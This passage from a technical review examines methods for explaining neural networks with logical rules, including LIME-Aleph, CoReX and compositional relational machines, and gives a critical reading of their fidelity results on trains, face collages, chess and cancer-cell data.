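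A filter like this makes the network smaller and any extracted rules easier to read. But it selects features by how well they predict the class. If "has a three-wheeled car" predicts the class almost as well as F5, the filter may keep that feature and drop F5 as redundant, which brings back the original problem.

More recent work reduces the number of examples instead. Luca, Paes and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Neurosymbolic Relational Learning*, start from the grouped version of bottom-clause propositionalisation, which is still slow because it builds a clause for every example. They build clauses for only a random sample and train CILP++ on those. Across seven sample sizes and five relational datasets, the results were competitive with those from the full training sets. In most experiments, using half of the examples gave the best results.

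That helps with speed, but a condition that occurs only in the omitted examples never becomes an input. If a structure occurs in just one training example, a sample of half the examples has an even chance of missing it. If it occurs in three, the chance is about one in eight. Missing it may hardly change the accuracy, since so few examples depend on the structure, but an explanation would get those examples wrong.

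Dash's large trial showed that richer chemical definitions help prediction, whereas Saha and colleagues found that restricted classes of features can be enough. These findings are compatible because Dash varied the chemical knowledge that features could use, while Saha and colleagues varied the form of the features. Neither finding shows whether the inputs include the particular relation that an explanation needs.

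Adding inputs also makes explanations harder to test. A program has to evaluate every feature on every object, and every 1,000 extra inputs add 15,000 weights to a network with 15 first-layer units. Each object also tends to have fewer neighbours within a fixed distance, so supplying more combinations can make a rule more expressive but leave less data to check it against.

### Learning rules by swapping parts of a picture

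If ILP works with the parts directly, nobody has to list the combinations in advance. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, do this for pictures with a method called LIME-Aleph. It explains one prediction at a time:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of cells and use LIME to select the k cells that matter most to the prediction.
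2. Record each cell's colour and the spatial relations between cells, such as `left_of` and `on`.
3. For each relation, swap the two cells in the picture and work out the new relations.
4. Run the network on each altered picture. If its score for the class is at least 0.8, the picture becomes a positive example. Otherwise it becomes a negative one.
5. Give the original picture, the altered pictures and their recorded relations to Aleph, which learns a rule.

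The test pictures were 32 pixels wide and showed coloured squares on a red background. The first concept was "a green square is left of a blue square". Rabold and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which passes small filters over a picture to detect patterns, and it reached 93% accuracy on this task. For one picture that the network classified correctly, the swaps gave three positive and four negative examples (counting the original). In the notation of the trains, the rule that Aleph learned amounts to:

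```
p(X) ← contains(X, Y), green(Y),
       contains(X, Z), blue(Z), left_of(Y, Z)
```

The rule requires one part, Y, to be both green and left of Z. A proxy rule over separate features, such as "contains a green square" and "contains a square that is left of another", could not require the same part to meet both conditions.

The rule agreed with the network on all seven examples. Seven is very few, but they are informative because each altered picture tests how changing a relation affects the prediction. The 2019 experiments on deep relational machines included no such tests.

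The second concept was harder. A tower had a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. With three cells selected, the rule required only that the cyan square stand on something, and it agreed with the network on 9 of 11 examples. Always answering "not a tower" would have been right on 6. With a fourth cell from the background, the rule required cyan to be above blue. Both rules hold for towers, but also for many other pictures. The logical language could describe the whole tower, so the weakness comes from the examples and the search.

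### Using the network's own layers to find the parts

Parts of real objects are harder to separate than squares on a grid. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, looked for these parts in the network's intermediate layers. They trained three well-known convolutional networks to distinguish collages of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in their normal positions from collages with these parts mixed up, and all three were more than 99% accurate.

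For each kind of part, they then trained a small linear detector on the outputs of one of the network's layers, using pictures with masks that marked the eyes, nose or mouth. If such a simple detector can find noses, the layer must contain information about noses. The detectors were rough. The overlap between the detected and marked regions, as a share of their combined area, was above 0.22 for every part and around 0.35 at best. The detectors still gave each part an approximate position, from which a program could work out which parts were above or to the left of others.

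Aleph learned from 100 pictures, 50 from each class that the network predicted. For the network VGG16, it found this rule:

```
face(F) ← contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
          contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B),
          contains(F, C), top_of(C, A)
```

The rule requires a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. The variable A makes both requirements apply to the same nose. Without a shared variable, a rule could require only that the picture has a nose, a mouth and some parts above others, which is true of the mixed-up faces too.

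The rule is exactly right if the collages only exchange parts among the four normal positions, even though it never mentions eyes. A nose with one part above it and another below must be in the nose's position, and a mouth below that nose must be in the mouth's position. The two eyes must then fill the two remaining positions. The rule is short because the data are so regular, and it would accept many strange faces of other kinds.

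On 1,998 test pictures, the rules agreed with the three networks on between 99.05% and 99.75% of predictions. The 100 pictures used for learning apparently came from the same set, but excluding them could lower these figures by only about 0.05 points. The networks' accuracy is a bigger problem. They were almost always right, so any rule that captures the true arrangement of a face would match them about 99% of the time, whatever the networks use to make their predictions.

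### CoReX and the parts nobody named

Masks require someone to decide beforehand which parts to look for. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with CoReX (concept- and relation-based explainer). CoReX traces a prediction back to the filters in the network's last convolutional layer and calculates how much each filter contributed and where in the picture. It assumes that each filter represents a concept and keeps the filters that contributed strongly. It then outlines the regions where they contributed and works out how those regions lie relative to one another. A person can inspect the regions afterwards and give the filters names such as "spout".

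The labels again come from the network. If it classifies a vase as a teapot, the picture counts as a positive example of a teapot. One of the resulting rules is:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle))
```

Under this rule, A is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle, and `pos` marks each part as having counted in favour of the class. The rule covers only teapots that face right, so CoReX needs other rules for the rest. Because the rule names its parts instead of using variables, two conditions about the spout concern the same part if the picture has only one spout region.

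Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on photographs labelled male or female, images of teapots and vases, images of healthy and cancerous tissue, and the face collages. The table lists CoReX's fidelity alongside that of the other two methods.

| Method and task | Examples for learning the rule | Examples for measuring fidelity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-Aleph, green left of blue | 7 | the same 7 | 100% |
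| LIME-Aleph, tower | 11 | the same 11 | 82% |
| Concept analysis, face collages | 100 | 1,998 | 99.05–99.75% |
| CoReX, four sets of pictures | 331 or more | apparently the same ones | 98.6–100% |

CoReX's "test" results are for pictures the network wasn't trained on. The rules for these pictures appear to have been learned from the pictures themselves, since the number of concepts in the rules differs between the training and test sets. Aleph also stores any positive example it can't cover with a general rule, which partly guarantees high agreement on the examples it learned from.

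The results on the photographs of men and women are still interesting because the network misclassified many of them. With "female" as the target class, it misclassified 57 of 400 test photographs, and the rules disagreed with it on only one of the 400, so they must have reproduced at least 56 of its mistakes. Rules that had learned the correct classes instead would have had a fidelity of about 86%.

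CoReX also lets researchers test whether the network depends on the concepts in the rules. Finzel and colleagues switched off the filters with low relevance, measured the network's performance, and then switched off the filters in the rules as well. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the network finds.

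| Pictures | F1, low-relevance filters off | F1, filters in the rules also off |
|---|---|---|
| Face collages, training | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Face collages, test | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female or male, test, target female | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tissue, test | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network clearly needed the filters used in the collage rules. It did just as well without the filters used in the teapot and tissue rules, so those rules can't fully explain its predictions. Switching off filters also tests only the parts. For example, switching off the "spout" filter doesn't show whether it matters that the spout is on the right. Swapping parts, as in LIME-Aleph, tests the relation itself.

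More freedom in choosing concepts can also make the rules harder to read. For the training collages, the CoReX rules used 44 concepts, while the 2021 rule used only a nose, a mouth and one other part. In a small study, four people with experience of birds ranked explanations of a network that classifies birds, and they preferred CoReX's combination of pictures and rules to either alone. They agreed fairly well about sparrows but very little about blackbirds, and their preference doesn't show that they understood the network better.

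### When a richer rule describes the wrong network

The same approach could give a deep relational machine rules such as:

```
Class(X, East) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
```

ILP would learn from `has_car`, `short` and `closed`, with the network's predictions as labels, so it could learn a rule that requires a single car to be both short and closed. But if the network's inputs are F1 to F4, the network gives T1 and T2 the same prediction. The rule separates T1 from T2, so it would disagree with the network on one of them.

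With enough examples, ILP would reject the linked rule. If the network predicts East for both trains, the linked rule misses T2, while the looser rule "has a short car and has a closed car" covers both. But if a small sample includes trains like T1 and none like T2, the two rules can tie with perfect fidelity. If relevance then breaks the tie, ILP may choose the linked rule, even though that rule describes a distinction the network can't make.

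A program can guard against it by constructing the missing example, a train like T2, and checking whether the network's inputs separate it from T1. If they don't, the linked rule must disagree with the network on one of the two trains. The richer language may still describe more clearly a distinction that the network can make. For example, if every car is either short or long and either closed or open, then "every car is short and closed" is easier to understand than "F1 and F2, but not F3 or F4".

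Image networks are different because they receive the whole picture. Swapping a green square and a blue one changes the pixels, so the network has the information it needs to respond to the relation between them. Later layers may still lose that information. Rabold and colleagues left out pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, because they expected them to discard information about position.

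For such networks, the limit can instead come from the information given to ILP. In one case, the network correctly recognised a teapot but the CoReX rules did not. The best rule required a spout, which had been left out of the background knowledge because its relevance for that picture was too low.

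## What does a network built from both operations gain?

A network can contain nodes that build complex features from simple ones, so it does not need to receive every complex feature as an input. Srinivasan and colleagues designed such a network in 2022 and called it a compositional relational machine (CRM). Its inputs are simple features, such as "has a short car". A program defines the feature for each later node by applying the conjunction operator (ρ2) or the linking operator (ρ1) to the definitions of the nodes before it. One node can therefore stand for F5, "has a car that is both short and closed", although F5 is not an input.

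A CRM can classify objects directly, but Srinivasan and colleagues mainly used it to explain black boxes, which are models that output predictions without reasons. The CRM learns to imitate the black box, and its feature definitions then serve as the explanation.

### A gate on every node

Each node has an arithmetic part, like a unit in any neural network, and a logical part. If node i receives the outputs of nodes j and k, its own output for an object x is

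hᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) × gᵢ( wⱼᵢ hⱼ(x) + wₖᵢ hₖ(x) )

Here hⱼ and hₖ are the outputs of the earlier nodes, the w's are weights, and gᵢ is an activation function such as max(0, z). The factor fᵢ(x) is the value of the node's feature, 1 or 0, so the node outputs 0 whenever its feature is false. An input node outputs the value of its feature, and a linking node has only one earlier node in its sum.

In an ordinary network, a hidden unit connected to "has a short car" and "has a closed car" may be active when only one of them is true, so its activity has no fixed meaning. If a node in a CRM is active, its feature is true of the object. The node can still be inactive when the feature is true, because negative weights can make gᵢ zero while the gate is open.

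A joining node's gate follows from the gates before it, but the program has to set a linking node's gate from the facts about the parts. Linking nodes can therefore add information that the inputs don't contain, so two trains with the same input values can get different predictions.

A deep relational machine could use the same information if it received the features of all these nodes as inputs. The CRM's advantage is that it builds these features from a shorter list and records how it built them.

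In *“Logically” Explainable Deep Networks and an application in drug discovery*, a talk about CRMs, Dash (2024) names Alan Turing's "unorganised machines" of 1948 as the inspiration for the computation. Turing's B-type networks had switches on the connections between their units.

### T1 and T2 in a small machine

A machine with four nodes can distinguish the two trains. T1 has a short closed car and a long open one, while T2 has a short open car and a long closed one.

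```
n1: has a short car  ───┐
                        ├─ρ2─> n3: has a short car ─ρ1─> n4: has a car that is
n2: has a closed car ───┘      and has a closed car      both short and closed
```

Suppose that training has set both weights into n3 to 1 and the weight from n3 to n4 to 0.5, and that the activation function is max(0, z).

| Node | Gate for T1 | Output for T1 | Gate for T2 | Output for T2 |
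|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n3 | 1 | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 |
| n4 | 1 | 1 × (0.5 × 2) = 1 | 0 | 0 × (0.5 × 2) = 0 |

The trains have the same values up to n3. At n4 the arithmetic still gives 1 for both, but T2 has no car that is both short and closed, so the gate closes and the output for T2 is 0.

A final layer turns the output of n4 into a prediction. If the score for East is twice that output and the score for West is always 1, T1 scores 2 for East and 1 for West. Softmax converts these scores into a 73% probability of East. T2 scores 0 for East and 1 for West, which gives a probability of 27%.

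### Building the machine at random

Srinivasan and colleagues construct the machine's structure at random:

1. Make an input node for each simple feature in a chosen set.
2. Add layers of joining nodes. For each new node, draw two earlier nodes at random and combine their definitions with ρ2.
3. Add layers of linking nodes. For each new node, draw an earlier node and use ρ1 to equate two of its part-variables.
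4. Connect the last of these nodes to an output layer with one unit for each class.

Doing all the joins before the links does not limit what can be derived in principle, because any derivation has an equivalent in that order. However, the order affects how many layers a feature needs.

No node before the output layer has more than two incoming connections, which is why Dash calls a CRM a "compressed" network. In an ordinary network, two consecutive layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, while a CRM layer of 100 nodes has at most 200 incoming weights.

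Which features the machine contains still depends on chance. The small language of trains has five simple features, which form ten pairs. If every pair is equally likely, ten draws have a 65% chance of including "has a short car" with "has a closed car", and 50 draws have a chance of more than 99%. That join has only two car-variables, so the only possible link gives F5. With 100 simple features there are 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 draws have about an 82% chance of missing any particular pair. A feature built from three or four simple ones needs several lucky draws in succession.

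A CRM for k independent properties can start from a list of about k simple features, but one that contained every combination would still need a node for each of the 2ᵏ − 1 features.

### Training on a black box's predictions

The CRM's labels are the black box's predictions on the training objects. For each object, a program first works out which gates are open. Dash describes the machine's structure as a template, and each object in effect gets its own version of the network.

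Training otherwise adjusts the weights as in any multilayer perceptron. The CRM code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *crm*, a page in a catalogue of open-source software, compares closed gates to dropout. But the features, rather than chance, determine which nodes are off.

The derivative of a node's output with respect to one of its weights shows the effect:

∂hᵢ / ∂wⱼᵢ = fᵢ(x) × gᵢ′(z) × hⱼ(x)

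where z is the weighted sum. If fᵢ(x) is 0, the derivative is 0, so an object never changes the incoming weights of a node whose feature is false of it. In the small machine, training on T2 can only change the constant score for West.

Training adjusts the weights but not the feature definitions, so it cannot create F5 if the random construction missed it. But the machine may learn to use a correlated feature in its place.

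### Reading off an explanation graph

A trained CRM may have hundreds of open nodes for one object, so an explanation needs a selection. Srinivasan and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015 that works backwards from the score for the predicted class. In a common version, it divides the score among the nodes of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. For a node with output hⱼ and a weight wⱼ towards that class, the share is

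hⱼ wⱼ / Σ hₘ wₘ

where the sum covers all the nodes in the layer.

Suppose the small machine also has a node n5 for "has a car that is both long and open". Node n5 outputs 1 for T1, and its weight towards East is 0.5. Node n4 contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the score for East and n5 contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so their shares are 80% and 20%.

According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the program picks the most relevant node in the layer just before the output and collects all the nodes that lead to it. Together, these nodes form the explanation graph, which for T1 consists of n4, n3, n2 and n1, as in the diagram above. A reader can trace "has a car that is both short and closed" back to the two simple features.

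The structured explanations of 2019 grouped the conditions of a finished rule, but these groups did not correspond to anything inside the network. In an explanation graph, the groups are nodes that the CRM used in its computation. A black box that makes the same predictions as the CRM may still compute them quite differently.

The graph for T1 leaves out n5, which matters little if n4 has 80% of the relevance. In a larger machine, 20 nodes might contribute about equally, and the graph would then show the history of one feature with perhaps 6% of the relevance. Readers should know that figure before relying on the graph.

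Predictions that depend on something missing are harder to explain. T2 is westbound in the small machine because n4 is closed, but no feature definition can state "has no short closed car". There is also no open node before the output layer from which LRP could trace the prediction. A larger machine might have a node for "has a long closed car", which is true of T2 and false of T1, and use it as evidence for West. The explanation would then name T2's long closed car, even though T2 is westbound because it has no short closed car.

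### Trains and chess, where the right explanation is known

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the explanations on synthetic data with known rules. They measured ordinary fidelity, which they call predictive fidelity, and explanatory fidelity, the share of cases in which the CRM's explanation is consistent with the known rule. The 2019 experiments on deep relational machines had no measure of explanatory fidelity, because nobody knows the complete rule for which compounds cause cancer.

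The two tasks were the trains problem and a standard ILP chess task whose positive examples are illegal positions of two kings and a rook.

| Task | Predictive fidelity | Explanatory fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chess | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The trains result shows that a CRM can find a linked feature and select it as the explanation, at least on a small problem with clean data.

On chess, 1,044 of the 10,000 explanations were inconsistent with the known rule. Of these, 1,033 were for positive positions in which the two kings stood on adjacent squares. Kings are adjacent in 420 of the 4,032 ways to place two of them on different squares, so a random sample of 10,000 positions would contain about 1,040 with adjacent kings. If the chess data resemble such a sample, nearly all positions with adjacent kings received an inconsistent explanation.

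Adjacent kings need a more complex description than a rook's attack. A rook threatens a king along one row or one column, while adjacent kings must be close in both row and column. A randomly built machine might lack a node that combines these two conditions, or LRP might assign more relevance to a node that captures only one of them.

The machine must still have classified more than half of these 1,044 positions correctly, because a predictive fidelity of 1.0, if rounded to one decimal place, allows at most 500 misclassified positions. Agreement on predictions therefore hid an error in the explanations, which a person checking the machine on real data, without a known rule, could not have detected.

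### Ten datasets of cancer cells

In their main demonstration, Srinivasan and colleagues trained CRMs to imitate a graph neural network on ten datasets from the NCI GI50 collection. The datasets record how chemical compounds affect the growth of human cancer cells in the laboratory, and the task is to predict whether a compound is active.

The CRMs agreed with the graph network on 81% of predictions on average, compared with 66% for a baseline that always predicts the more common class. Using the CRMs instead of the baseline cuts disagreements by a little under half, from 34% to 19%. On two of the ten datasets, however, the CRMs did worse than the baseline, so their margin on the other eight must have averaged more than 18 percentage points.

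The CRMs beat the baseline on eight of ten datasets, but that count is not decisive on its own. If each were equally likely to win on any dataset, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The size of the average margin is better evidence that the CRMs learned something about the network. Their explanations deserve little trust on the two datasets where they lost, because the baseline's constant answer imitates the network better there.

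When the CRM and the graph network disagree, the explanation graph supports a class that the network did not predict. An average fidelity of 81% therefore leaves roughly one prediction in five without a usable explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues also consider an ensemble of separately built CRMs and count a match if any of them agrees with the network.

This is a sensible way to find an explanation, because the network's prediction is already known and the program can look for a machine that matches it. But it is a very generous measure of fidelity. With two classes, a machine that always answers "active" and another that always answers "inactive" would together score 100%. Five machines guessing at random would together score about 97%. A high ensemble score shows that an explanation will usually be available, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation is good.

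A single CRM may disagree with the graph network for two reasons. The graph network works from the molecule's atoms and bonds, whereas the CRM receives a selection of relational features, so the network may separate two compounds for which those features are identical. Alternatively, the CRM may have the necessary features but fail to learn how to use them.

Fidelity also limits how much a CRM and the network can differ in accuracy. On a two-class task, a CRM that agrees with the network on 81% of the compounds can be at most 19 percentage points more or less accurate than the network.

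### How complete were the machines?

In theory, the two operators can build every feature that the modes allow, if the inputs include the feature's basis and there are enough steps. The experiments restricted both the inputs and the number of steps, as any practical program must.

Inputs could have at most two conditions. "Has a short car" fits this limit, but "has a car with a triangular load" took three conditions in the earlier language. The operators can't build that feature from shorter simple ones because it is itself a simple feature. No permitted input could include a load's shape, since referring to the load already takes two conditions. The background knowledge can avoid this problem by combining several properties in one predicate. In the code's documentation, `has_load` gives both the shape and number of a car's loads, so a clause such as `has_car(X, Y), has_load(Y, square, 3)`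 needs only two conditions.

The machines had a depth of at most three. F5 takes two layers, one joining and one linking. "Has a car that is short, closed and three-wheeled" takes four layers, one more than the limit, because it needs two joins to combine its three simple features and then two links to make the three cars the same car.

Srinivasan and colleagues also filtered features by support and precision. Support is the number of examples for which a feature is true, and precision is the share of those examples that belong to the target class. These filters save time but can remove the parts of a good feature. In the earlier example, all 300 trains have a short car and a closed car, and the 180 with a short closed car are eastbound. F5 has a precision of 100%, while "has a short car" and "has a closed car" each have 60%. A filter requiring inputs to have at least 70% precision would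 discard both, and the machine could no longer build F5.

The most important restriction is that Srinivasan and colleagues used ρ1, the separate linking step, only for the trains. They omitted it for chess and the cancer data because the modes there already allowed equalities as conditions.

Equalities inside the inputs don't fully replace ρ1. An equality in an input can connect only the parts mentioned in that same input. Take this feature:

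```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), has_car(X, Z), Y = Z
```

A definition that only equates two car-variables is true of every train with a car. Joining it to "has a short car" and "has a closed car" gives each of the three definitions its own car-variables, so the equality doesn't affect the short car or the closed one. T2 still satisfies the joined definition, and only an equality added after the join, as in ρ1, would exclude it.

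This makes little difference for chess. Each position has exactly one rook and one king of each colour, so two mentions of the same piece must refer to the same square. But a molecule can have several rings, so joining alone still can't express that the chlorine atom and the nitro group in the earlier example are on the same ring.

Without linking nodes, every feature in a CRM is a conjunction of its inputs. Three joining layers can combine up to 2³ = 8 inputs, but a proxy rule with eight conditions over the same inputs expresses the same feature. The cancer experiments therefore can't show that a CRM expresses more than a proxy rule, however well the CRM imitates the graph network. Chemical predicates that describe a structure of several rings in one condition may supply some of the missing links, but they would do the same for a proxy rule.

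Presentations of CRMs can obscure this point. The documentation lists "has a car that is both short and closed" as a first-layer feature. Dash's talk likewise gives, as an example of a simple feature, a clause that puts two separate conditions on the same part. Under the 2022 definition, such a clause normally has two final conditions and so isn't simple. A machine that receives F5 as an input can separate T1 from T2 without using ρ1, and so can any deep relational machine.

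### Against the ILP proxy rules

Srinivasan and colleagues describe how CRMs differ from their 2019 proxy rules but report no experiment comparing the two. The published fidelity figures aren't directly comparable. The 2019 rules averaged 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and the distance limit, against 0.81 for the CRMs on the cancer data. However, each of those rules had to match only the few neighbours used to choose it, whereas one CRM has to match a network across a whole dataset. The black boxes and the data also differed.

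A proxy rule is also more general than an explanation graph. A rule such as "East if F1 and F2" gives a prediction for every train that meets its conditions, so anyone can look for exceptions. An explanation graph shows only that a feature is true of one train and contributed most to the prediction for that train. The CRM might predict West for another train with the same feature if other nodes outweigh it. A program could turn the feature at the top of the graph into a rule and measure its fidelity among the train's neighbours, so that both methods could be compared on fidelity.

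A fair comparison would give both methods the same black box and the same simple features, on data where the correct explanation requires a link between parts. It would also include a third method, a proxy rule whose inputs include all the features of the CRM's nodes. If that rule did as well as the CRM, the benefit would come from the linked features, which can be supplied to any network. If the CRM did better, some of the benefit would come from its layered structure.

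Neither such a trial nor a larger set of experiments with CRMs seems to have appeared by October 2026. Dash's talk in December 2024 presented the same two kinds of evaluation, on synthetic data and on the cancer cells. The trains problem is therefore still the only reported test of separate linking steps.
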